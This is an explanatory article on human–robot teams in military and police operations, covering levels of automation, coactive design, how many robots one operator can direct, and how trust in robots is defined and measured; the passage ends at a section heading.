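# Human–Robot Teams in Military and Police Operations: Trust, Communication and Predictability

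## What is a human–robot team?

A human–robot team consists of one or more people and one or more robots whose actions depend on each other as they work on a shared task. Armies and police forces have used such teams for decades, mostly in bomb disposal, where a robot can handle the device while people stay at a distance. For most of that time, a person directly controlled nearly everything the robot did. Robots now carry out parts of a job without step-by-step control, so the people beside them have to judge what they will do next. Researchers study that judgement as a question of trust, and many hold that trust in a robot depends on being able to predict its actions.

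Seattle's bomb squad is a simple example. In November 2026 the city's police presented Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics. Some of the squad's older robots are nearly 20 years old, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). Spot weighs less than 100 pounds, travels in an ordinary pickup truck and climbs stairs. According to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026), an operator nearly a mile away would use the robot's arm to find a door handle, then open the door and send the robot into the room with the suspected explosive. The operator would then take manual control of the arm, lift the device and put it in a safe container. The police say that Spot cannot carry weapons and does not use AI to make independent decisions.

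### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a robot's capacity to choose and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction. The arm has almost none while the Seattle operator is moving it by hand. This is teleoperation, in which a person continuously controls the robot's movements from a distance. The US Navy and Marine Corps ordered 34 teleoperated robots in January 2026. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*, reports that the robot's arm can lift nearly 300 pounds and that vibrations sent back to the operator give some sense of touch from a safe distance.

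Under supervised autonomy, a robot does part of the work by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. IET's *MOD successfully trials robot dogs for bomb disposal* reports that a robot dog opened and closed doors autonomously in a trial by Britain's Ministry of Defence. It also climbed stairs, inspected improvised bombs and fired disruptors, which break a bomb apart before it can detonate. A person working with such a robot can direct it to a door and let the software open it.

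A robot acts independently when nobody has to approve its next step. For weapons, the most commonly cited definition comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers any system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and adds that there is still no agreed test for whether a machine counts as a fully autonomous weapon. The bomb-disposal equivalent would be a robot that searched a building, classified a bag as containing a bomb and fired on it, with the team outside finding out only afterwards. The distinction between supervised and independent action can be unclear in practice, for example when an operator is nominally supervising a robot but has lost the video link.

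A robot's autonomy can vary by function, so it would be a mistake to give the whole robot a single rating. Hepworth and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum that applies to movement and to other functions, such as sensing, identifying and engaging a target. When Spot climbs a staircase, its own software does the stepping and balancing, but the remote technician decides whether to touch the bomb. The police statement about independent decisions is therefore fair if it means the decisions that would matter at an inquest, but not quite true of how the robot moves its legs. An armed robot could likewise steer itself along a track and around ditches while a person made every decision to use force. Engineers use scales known as levels of automation to describe how much of each function a machine takes over.

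### Trust, reliance, reliability and predictability

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a robot in a situation where its failure could do harm. Reliance is how the person acts toward the robot, such as whether they use it, follow it or override it. Trust and reliance can easily differ. A bomb technician may have little trust in a robot and still send it, because the alternative is to put on a padded suit and walk up to the bomb.

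Reliability is how often a robot performs a task correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the robot will do, including when and how it will fail. A robot that loses its radio link behind every thick wall is unreliable there but quite predictable, so a team can plan around the walls. In *The Quiet Professional*, a doctoral study of bomb-disposal personnel (Carpenter, 2013), a US Army technician described a robot that would be driving towards the target and suddenly start spinning in circles. The technician had no idea why. Even if the spinning happened less often than the radio failures, it would be harder to plan for. Trust is called calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in the conditions at hand.

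### Teammate or tool?

People have long disagreed about whether a robot can be a member of the team or only part of its equipment. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to two computing pioneers of the 1960s: J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a partner, and Douglas Engelbart, who saw it as an extension of the person in control. Some military writers now lean toward Licklider's view. Hepworth and colleagues, for example, describe the machine's role in command structures as shifting from tool to teammate.

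One possible requirement for a teammate is a shared goal. Under mission command, which most Western militaries profess, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A good subordinate who sees that the plan no longer serves the purpose will change the plan, but a robot that has only a waypoint will still go there. *Tools or Teammates?*, a 2023 discussion among human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, reports a related objection from sceptics, that autonomous systems have limited self-awareness and lack robust mental models, meaning working pictures of how things behave and why.

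Those who argue that a robot can be a teammate usually compare it to a search-and-rescue dog. The dog doesn't understand the wider operation and can't explain itself, but people still count it as part of the team. Dog and handler watch each other, and each adjusts to what the other does. If this mutual adjustment is enough, robots can qualify by degrees. A teleoperated arm does not qualify, but a robot that slows down because the patrol has slowed down partly does. *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008) set a higher standard, requiring the conversational abilities that people expect of teammates, which robots lacked at the time. Machines now converse far better, so that objection is much weaker.

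The comparison with a dog does not help with accountability, because nobody can court-martial a dog or a robot. Australian military doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has. If every teammate must answer for its own conduct, no robot now in service qualifies as a teammate. It is more workable to require accountability of the team as a whole, so that some person answers for whatever the robot does. Calling the robot a "teammate" is then harmful when it lets people forget who that person is.

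Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports the criticism that calling robots teammates encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what machines do better, such as sensing things people cannot. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objects in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* that calling an AI system a partner treats it as human, when only its answers matter. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a third option, the sidekick, which does some of the work and helps others do theirs. The question remains unsettled, and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) devotes a set of essays to it.

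What we call a team matters in practice because the label seems to change how people behave. According to ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, found that people caught 18% fewer errors in work they believed came from an "AI employee" than in work they believed came from a chatbot. In *Cracking the Case Together* (2026), people who perceived an AI system as a teammate or colleague felt more team cohesion and talked to it more collaboratively. More cohesion combined with less checking would be a problem for a bomb squad. But both studies used software rather than robots, and no participants were in danger. *What's in a Name?* (2026) also warns that use of the term "teammate" has grown faster than the evidence about its effects.

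A simulation experiment came closer to security work. Each of 118 psychology students at an American university played a soldier travelling ahead of a motorcade through a computer-generated town, checking for threats with a robot partner they never saw. At each of 24 stops, they looked at the street for about 20 seconds, then received a text message with the robot's verdict, safe or threatening, and its reasons. Half the students received physical reasons, such as traces of chemicals or a weapon-shaped object on an X-ray. The other half received reasons about people's states of mind, which the robot had supposedly inferred from breathing, speech or posture. The researchers assumed that physical reasons would make students see the robot as an advanced tool, and that psychological reasons would make them see it as a teammate. They expected students to trust the tool more.

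Average trust was about the same in both groups, around 3.5 on a five-point scale. Trust depended instead on whether the verdict matched the look of the street. It was near 4 when a run-down, angry-looking scene brought a warning or a tidy one brought an all-clear, and near 2.5 when the verdict and scene clashed.

The framing also affected how closely students' trust in the robot was related to their existing views of robots, which they had reported in questionnaires beforehand. In the group given psychological reasons, students who already had confidence in robots that judge people also tended to trust this one (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). In the group given physical reasons, the correlation was −0.10, too small to treat as a relation. So two officers who go out with the same teammate-like robot may start with quite different levels of trust because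 of views they already held. It is unclear how far this result can be relied on. The framing was mild, since students in the psychological group rated the robot's judgements as only slightly more psychological than the others did (3.24 against 2.81 out of 5). Nobody found out whether the robot had been right, and the students reported their trust without having to risk anything on it.

### Attachment to robots

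Bomb-disposal personnel have a stake in whether a robot is a tool or a teammate, and their accounts don't fit neatly on either side of that dispute. Carpenter interviewed 23 of them from the US military, 22 men and one woman, about the robots they used every day, which were remotely operated and had little or no autonomy. Asked to define a robot, every one of them called it a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical.

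Many of the same people named their robots. One team had a robot called Elly, whose operator used endearments to coax it through delicate work. Another team had a Fido, and an operator called Edison named his robot Ed. Three soldiers slept most nights of the week in a truck with a robot called Danielle, until a bomb destroyed the robot. The day after an Air Force technician lost a robot to an explosion, a sign written in the robot's voice appeared at the base, asking the operator why he had killed it. One Navy chief described a rush of feelings after losing a robot: anger at being a step closer to having to get out of the truck, some melancholy, and relief that it had been the robot and not the crew. Others described the robot as an extension of their hands, and one claimed you could tell who was driving it from the way it moved.

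Carpenter calls this mixture the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. The people in the study knew the robot was a machine and were mostly joking when they treated it as anything else. Their relationship with it was one-way and seldom included what they valued in human colleagues, above all constantly talking through a problem before the team leader decides.

The interviewees said that attachment to a robot does not change decisions, since the robot is there so that a person need not be. One qualified this by saying that every robot has its quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and that an operator who loses a robot after four months has to learn a new one from scratch. Part of what looks like fondness may be that operators value a robot whose behaviour they have learned to expect.

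PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented its headline as Carpenter's conclusion, but the dissertation leaves the effect on decisions as a question for later research. Its evidence could not have settled the question, because the sample was small and Carpenter had only the technicians' own accounts of how they had acted. A soldier who had hesitated to risk a favourite robot might not want to say so.

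### Robots in use in 2026

Tracked, remotely operated bomb-disposal robots are still standard equipment for armies and large police forces, which now also use four-legged robots such as Spot. Armies also use wheeled and tracked ground vehicles to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, and some of these vehicles carry weapons. Small drones far outnumber ground robots. Human pilots fly most of them by video link, but software can take over more and more of the flight, including the final approach to a target on some military models. *Robot dog deploying flame thrower*, an article in the British Army's magazine Soldier, mentions drones that use AI to identify threats and watch a safety cordon. Larger aircraft include helicopters that can fly themselves, with or without a pilot aboard, and uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Police forces mainly use drones as cameras,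 to search for people or to look at the scene of an emergency before officers arrive, and their ground robots are mostly unarmed.

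## How is work divided between people and robots?

The traditional way to divide work between people and machines is to list the functions a job requires and assign each to whichever does it better. Engineers call this function allocation. The psychologist Paul Fitts published the best-known list of the relative strengths of people and machines in 1951. A bomb squad using this approach would send the robot to the device and leave a technician to judge what the device is. In the most familiar form of function allocation, supervisory control, a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and then monitors how they perform.

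Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) note in *Coactive Design* that the suitability of a person or machine for a task varies over time and between situations. A robot that drives itself well along a dry corridor may need a human driver once the sprinklers come on. Researchers therefore looked for ways to move functions between people and robots during a job, which required them to describe how much of a function the machine was performing at any moment.

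### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and machines in 1978. It describes who chooses an action, who can stop it and what the person is told about it.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | Lists the available options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
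| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it judges that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A difference of one level of automation can have serious consequences. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode (level 5), an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode (level 6), the operator has about 15 seconds to veto one. Crews typically left the system in automatic mode, according to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In March and April 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy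 F/A-18. Nearby Patriot batteries could make false targets appear on the operator's screen, and 15 seconds was too short to identify them.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level of automation. A search robot might collect images on its own, suggest which ones show a person, and leave the choice of what to do entirely to an officer. Cummings and colleagues write that people with too much automation lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, and are slow to diagnose a failure and take over, while those with too little are overloaded by routine work under time pressure.

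### The objection from interdependence

If two Patriot crews were both at level 6, but one had a clean display and the other a screen full of false targets, only the first would have a useful veto. Johnson and colleagues make roughly this complaint about methods based on allocation, which help a designer decide what to automate but leave out how people and machines will depend on each other once the machine is doing its share. The article cites the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who remarked that coordination problems disappear if you take the assignment of tasks literally, though these problems persist in real teams.

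The group had run into this problem as part of a team in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This increased automation, but it also removed the moment at which the operator had been checking the grasp, and the robot could not detect whether it had grasped the hose.

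After many failures, the team made the script advance one step at a time and displayed the next movement beforehand. The operator could then see a bad grasp coming but still had to abort and start again, so the team let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the hose task, the operators used 50 scripts, half of them without intervening. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. The improvement came from changing what the operator could see and do while the robot worked, and had little to do with the robot's skill at grasping.

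### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues call their alternative coactive design. The designer first breaks the job into parts, as is conventional, and identifies the knowledge, sensing, decisions and physical abilities that each part requires. The designer then lists the ways the team could do each part, naming one member as the performer and the others as possible supporters, and colours each entry in a table.

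For the performer, green means able to do the part alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means none. But for a supporter, orange means the performer cannot do without the help, yellow means the help would make success more likely, green means it would save time or effort, and red means the supporter can give no useful help. Johnson and colleagues call required help a "hard" dependency and optional help a "soft" one, and suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

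Suppose two police officers and a four-legged robot have to search an office building at night. One officer stays outside with a tablet and operates the robot. The other covers the corridor from just inside the entrance. With the robot as performer, part of the table might look like this:

| Part of the search | Robot | What an officer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Walk and map the corridor | Green: can do it alone | Green: the operator has a floor plan and knows a shorter route |
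| Get through a sprung fire door | Orange: can turn the handle but not hold the door | Orange: the covering officer has to hold it |
| Find anyone in a room | Yellow: misses people behind furniture | Yellow: the operator watches the video and catches some of them |
| Judge whether a person is a threat | Red: cannot do it | An officer has to become the performer, with the robot's camera and microphone in support |

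Function allocation could end with the first two columns. Coactive design also involves identifying what each pairing requires in observability (how well others can see a team member's status and knowledge), predictability, and directability (how far others can change what it does during the task). Johnson and colleagues base their emphasis on predictability partly on earlier work about the requirements of joint activity.

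To catch people a robot misses when it searches a room, the operator needs the video and some indication of which corners the camera has not covered. The robot has to pause somewhere predictable, such as at each doorway, or it will enter the next room while the operator is still studying the last one. The operator must also be able to send it back to look behind a desk.

The covering officer at the fire door has different needs. This officer is holding a weapon, has no tablet, and must leave cover to hold the door. The officer needs to know when the robot will arrive, be sure that it will not push through early, and be able to stop it on the spot. A good video feed to the operator provides none of this. The table therefore has to specify who needs to know what about whom, and "the robot should be transparent" would be useless as a specification because it leaves this out.

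Remedies also create new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog to help with navigation and then needs a way to control where the dog goes. In the office building, the officer holding the door is no longer watching the corridor, so somebody has to tell that officer if the robot sees movement. The method therefore ends by checking how each change has affected the rest of the table. If the department later buys a robot arm that can hold doors, it should ask what the officer at the door used to notice.

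The contest gives some evidence that this way of working is effective. DARPA limited the teams' communication bandwidth to encourage autonomy. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for using more bandwidth and designed for close cooperation between operator and robot. It finished first of 26 teams with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. On the hose task, its operators gave 99% of their arm commands through a virtual arm on the screen that turned red when a position was out of reach. The team also kept the older joint-by-joint control, without which it would have failed three of its five runs. But a contest compares whole teams, including their programmers and walking software, and Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method.

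### Delegation by plays

A team can also settle much of the division of labour before a job starts by agreeing on a set of named routines, or plays. During the job, a person only has to call a play and perhaps adjust it. Our two officers might have a play called "clear floor", in which the robot goes clockwise, stops at every doorway and waits for the operator's go-ahead. The covering officer can then predict the robot's next stop without seeing a screen.

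In the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander at a time directed a swarm of about 100 small ground and air robots through a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a library of tactics that included surveying a building, cordoning it off and exploring its interior. The commander chose a tactic and a place, and software could select nearby robots with the right equipment. Robots with low batteries could swap out automatically, and a synthetic voice announced when a tactic had failed. In remarks published by Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

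Plays only cover situations that someone has thought of in advance. A robot following "clear floor" has no agreed behaviour for a flooded stairwell or a child who tries to touch it, so the team must again work out who can do what. Plays are probably best seen as a way to store the results of an interdependence analysis so that nobody has to repeat it under pressure.

### What can be said for levels

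Cummings and colleagues' account partly supports the use of levels, although they were not replying to Johnson. Along with the four-stage model, they cite a 2003 proposal by Christopher Miller and Parasuraman to divide each stage into smaller tasks with their own levels, which makes the scale fairly similar to the rows of a coactive table. They also cite experiments in which performance and awareness improved when automation increased and decreased with the operator's workload.

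Cummings and colleagues showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions, each with a different level of automation. The personnel generally agreed that the more manual display required too much work, but they also felt that the more automated one left out detail they needed to understand the problem.

Johnson and colleagues would answer that a designer still has to identify what to adjust and when, and that the effect of a change on the whole team is hard to predict. That seems a fair criticism of using levels as a design method, but few methods are better than the scale for settling authority. A commander needs to know whether a weapon requires approval or only allows a veto, and a rating of "level 5" or "level 6" makes that clear immediately. Interdependence analysis is then needed to find out whether the person with the veto can use it.

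### How many robots can one person direct?

Armies and police forces hope that autonomy will let one person direct several robots. The usual estimate of how many comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, who called the number fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, it takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or a fifth of the person's time, so one person can direct five such robots.

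Now suppose the robot works just as well but sometimes turns into a side room without warning, so the operator checks on it every 15 seconds. Neglect time is now 15 seconds, and fan-out drops to two. The team loses three robots' worth of work because the robot is unpredictable, even if every side room was worth searching.

Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users who distrust a robot step in much sooner. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood found that this mattered when measuring neglect time. They first left simulated robots alone in a maze until the robots got stuck, but the resulting times were consistently longer than the times for which people actually left them alone. Users could see a dead end coming and redirected the robot early. Many also did not trust it to get around small obstacles, so they gave it short, safe goals. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring how long a robot stayed active after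 each command.

Olsen and Wood then held races with prize money, in which each player had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets. In a maze with dense obstacles, players kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots active at once, and 5.1 of the robots that could plan a path around what they sensed. With fewer obstacles, players kept 9.1 of the planning robots active. A smaller screen, which forced players to scroll, reduced the number of active planning robots in the denser maze from 5.1 to 4.0. The robots never crashed or broke down, and Olsen and Wood acknowledge that this made players more trusting than they would be in reality.

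Goodrich and Johnson have since helped to revise the formula. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into the time a robot can manage alone and the time the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. In their experiment, as they had predicted, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. In a second experiment, reported in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), the new model was again more accurate. Operators can presumably either overestimate or underestimate how long a robot can manage alone. An operator who thinks a robot can manage for two minutes when it can manage for only one will leave it idle for the second minute. According to this model, calibrated trust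 measurably increases the number of robots one person can keep busy.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that when people intervened varied with their expertise, although the robot's situation had a larger effect. A fan-out figure measured with experts may therefore be wrong for a patrol shift with less expert operators.

### Limits of the formula

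The formula treats robots as independent and interchangeable, but robots searching the same building can block one another or need help from two people at once. It also treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood argue that it should grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to work out which robot needs attention and then recall what it was doing. Sometimes an operator could manage more robots than the job can use, since a sixth robot adds nothing in a building with five rooms.

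Averages also hide the possibility that two robots need help at the same moment. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* shows that variation in both times, and the order in which the person serves the robots, can change how many a person can manage. Its maximum was always equal to or higher than fan-out, whereas Perkins and colleagues found that the older models overestimate. The results most likely differ because the scheduling result came from mathematics and simulation, while Perkins and colleagues dealt with people who misjudge their robots. For police and military use, the formula also leaves out the consequences of delay. Waiting a minute for help only slows a mapping robot's work, but the same delay could be fatal when a robot is facing an armed suspect.

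### What trials have measured

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
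|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones effectively while remaining aware of the situation. The limit may be lower where safety is concerned, because in their data nearly all the loss of awareness about the drones' status came between 5 and 10. Overload may also explain less of the drop in output at 15 drones than it seems to, because the drones were running out of points to inspect. The buildings had only 532, and 15 drones at 32.1 each makes about 480. One licensed pilot said that in the real world "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". With 15, pilots largely stopped directing the drones and dealt with problems as they came up. The study had only six pilots,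 so none of these numbers is precise.

Older work on simulated missile control found a higher limit on how many missiles one operator can handle. Cummings and colleagues report that operators who gave only high-level instructions did markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. They also report that air traffic control studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

The number of robots can also change during a job, as some fail and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished partway through, and asked what colour it had been. When the swarm shrank slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than if it had been its new size all along, and when it grew slightly, they tended to report a lower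 one. These differences disappeared when the size changed by eight drones, but accuracy then fell after increases and rose after decreases. The task was only to notice a missing drone, which software could often do, so we can learn little from it about giving orders. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define one swarm size that people can manage in general.

One commander at Fort Campbell could handle 100 robots mainly because the commanders mostly directed groups. If one 15-second order sets ten robots to work for a minute, the formula gives five groups, or 50 robots, even if no robot needs less attention than before. Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from physiological and other measurements and classified only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload. However, there were only two commanders, both trained on the system, and coded tags stood in for the enemy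 fighters, civilians and bombs. Industry is also pursuing group control. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* (2026) reports flight trials of a system meant to let one operator control drones that work together.

An operator has to command robots as a group to direct large numbers of them, but can then see less of what each robot is doing and has less power to redirect it. Perkins (2025) measured these drawbacks across three experiments in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*. A commander who sends twenty camera drones to cordon off a block probably doesn't need to know that one is stuck in a tree. If the robots are armed, somebody has to be able to find and stop one that is doing something it shouldn't, so the number one person can direct may be much closer to five than to a hundred.

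## What does it mean to trust a robot, and how is trust measured?

An operator may leave a robot alone for two minutes because they trust it to manage, or only because another robot is stuck. To distinguish trust from reliance, most researchers start from *Trust in automation* (2004), in which Lee and See defined trust as an attitude. In their definition, trust is a person's expectation that a machine, or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something.

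In this account, trust is an attitude toward a machine, shaped by beliefs that people form from experience, training and gossip. The attitude shapes their intention to use the machine or not, and the intention leads to reliance, the act of using it, if circumstances allow. Some definitions instead treat trust as the intention, a willingness to be vulnerable. Many questionnaires mix the two ideas, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*.

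Lee and See argue that trust guides how much people rely on a machine when it is too complex to understand completely and the situation calls for more than following a procedure. A technician who steers a robot's arm by hand can watch every movement, but has to rely on trust when the robot goes around a corner to search on its own.

Trust in a robot can rest on three kinds of information. Performance is what the robot does, including how reliable, capable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. For example, a police officer who trusts a search robot because it found the hidden person in nine of its last ten exercises is relying on performance. A colleague who knows that the robot looks for body heat can also judge its process. In a boiler room on a hot night,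 she has reason to trust it less before it has made any mistake, while the first officer knows only its past results.

Lee and See write that trust resting on a single basis can be fragile. They cite an experiment in which operators read a description of what some automation was for and began with high trust in its purpose, which shows that people do not always start with performance. A police force that has read the manufacturer's brochure but not yet run the robot through a building is in a similar position.

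### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See argue that trust is more likely to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the robot can do, if it is specific to particular functions and conditions. An officer might reasonably trust a robot to climb stairs but not to recognise a weapon, and trust its camera less once the room fills with smoke. Someone who trusts a robot equally for every function and in all conditions will trust it too much or too little in some cases, even if their trust is right on average.

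Poorly calibrated trust can lead to misuse, which is relying on a machine when one should not, or disuse, which is rejecting help it could have given. In a well-known military example of misuse, a Patriot crew shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, recount that the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile and raised an alert. The tactical director then ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, that order caused it to fire a few seconds later, killing the pilot.

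Investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues also point to an air-defence culture that encouraged such trust, training that gave too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from threats, and fear of a chemical attack. It is hard to know how much of the crew's behaviour came from trust in the strict sense, because a director who expected chemical weapons might have given the same order while doubting what the screen showed.

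Disuse attracts less attention because people seldom trace an accident back to it. For example, a police robot might find people in dark warehouses about as well as two officers do, but report a rolled-up carpet as a person in its first month. A sergeant who waited 40 minutes for an armed unit because of the mistake tells the whole station, and officers start leaving the robot in the van and searching on foot. The robot is as capable as before, but officers now face risks they could have avoided by using it.

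### Performance trust and moral trust

Calibration compares trust with capability, but a weapon can be capable and still not deserve anyone's trust. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people understand words related to trust, and found that the words fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the last two moral trust.

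Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies this distinction to weapons. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them almost without error, yet ignore whether civilians are nearby. It would deserve performance trust but not moral trust, because the law of war often forbids a strike that would kill too many civilians for the military gain. A second system that holds fire when it detects civilians would strike less reliably, but could be more ethical for that reason. Wood adds that trust depends on the mission. An army unit fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would find deeply untrustworthy.

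Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, report that some people reject the word "trust" for machines because a machine has no intentions and so can be neither ethical nor sincere. Balis and O'Neill keep the word, but define it as expectations about how the AI will perform, without assuming that it has any motive. This definition seems to leave out the moral half of what Malle and Ullman found. Lee and See note that automation embodies the intentions of its designers, which offers a way to keep that half. A soldier who calls a drone unethical can then mean that its makers left out a safeguard, or that a commander sent it on the wrong mission. On this reading, moral trust in a robot is largely trust in the people who design and command it.

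### Questionnaires

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies 30 ways of measuring trust, more than half of which ask people to report their own trust. The most widely used published questionnaire is a checklist by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues (2000). People rate 12 statements about a system, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust (for example, that the system is deceptive). The statements are general enough for almost any machine, which makes comparisons easy, but none of them covers working beside a machine that moves or shoots.

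Jian's group treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the distrust answers and average all 12. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Their answers did not fit a single scale, but fitted separate scales for trust and distrust reasonably well. An officer may be confident that a robot will find a suspect and also afraid that it will hurt him. Averaging would give that officer the same middling score as a colleague with no strong feelings about the robot.

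Many researchers write their own questions to measure trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, a 2025 review of studies with robots, 26.5% of the papers did so, while 20.6% used validated instruments. A single question such as "how much do you trust the robot?" takes seconds to answer in the middle of a task, but the results are hard to compare with those of other studies. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* that even two established scales measured different things.

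Kristin Schaefer's trust scale, made for robots, has 40 items, with a shorter version of 14. People estimate what percentage of the time the robot will behave in a given way. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) contrasts this with a scale for industrial robots that includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". Schaefer's percentages measure a judgement of performance, while the industrial scale measures more of a bodily reaction. A soldier could rate a heavy tracked vehicle as 95% reliable and still jump out of its way. The percentage also doesn't show whether the soldier can tell when the vehicle is about to fail.

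Malle and Ullman's questionnaire measures both moral trust and performance trust. It has 16 items, and people can decline to answer any they think do not apply to a machine. Researchers can also use only part of it. *Intent-Handover* (2025), a study of a robot that hands objects to people, used the parts of a revised version that cover competence, reliability and benevolence.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* that frequent self-reports can also disrupt the interaction researchers want to study. Their 51 participants, who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors, filled in Schaefer's short version before each session. A long questionnaire can usually show what someone felt before or after a search, but not at a particular moment during it, such as when the robot stopped in a doorway.

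### The US Army's scale for AI-enabled weapons

Researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center thought existing trust questionnaires were too general for weapons in battle. The data behind them also came mainly from civilians or from young service members with little operational experience. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live fire with armed drones and a four-legged robot.

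On the new questionnaire, soldiers could say whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for actions that could get someone killed, including staying concealed, giving covering fire, protecting a flank, avoiding fire on friendly troops and carrying out kill orders without micromanagement. This choice is much closer to a soldier's real decision than a general statement about dependability. The soldiers had also seen equipment fail. One live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken, and the four-legged robot malfunctioned before two of its six users could finish setting up its weapon.

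The first version of the questionnaire did not measure trust well. Mezzacappa and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers vary together, and got four groups. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive statements about trust, but these ran in the opposite direction to what the team expected. They conclude that the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. None of the actions they list involves sparing civilians, so a soldier's answers could reveal a good deal about performance trust but very little about moral trust.

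### Measuring what people do

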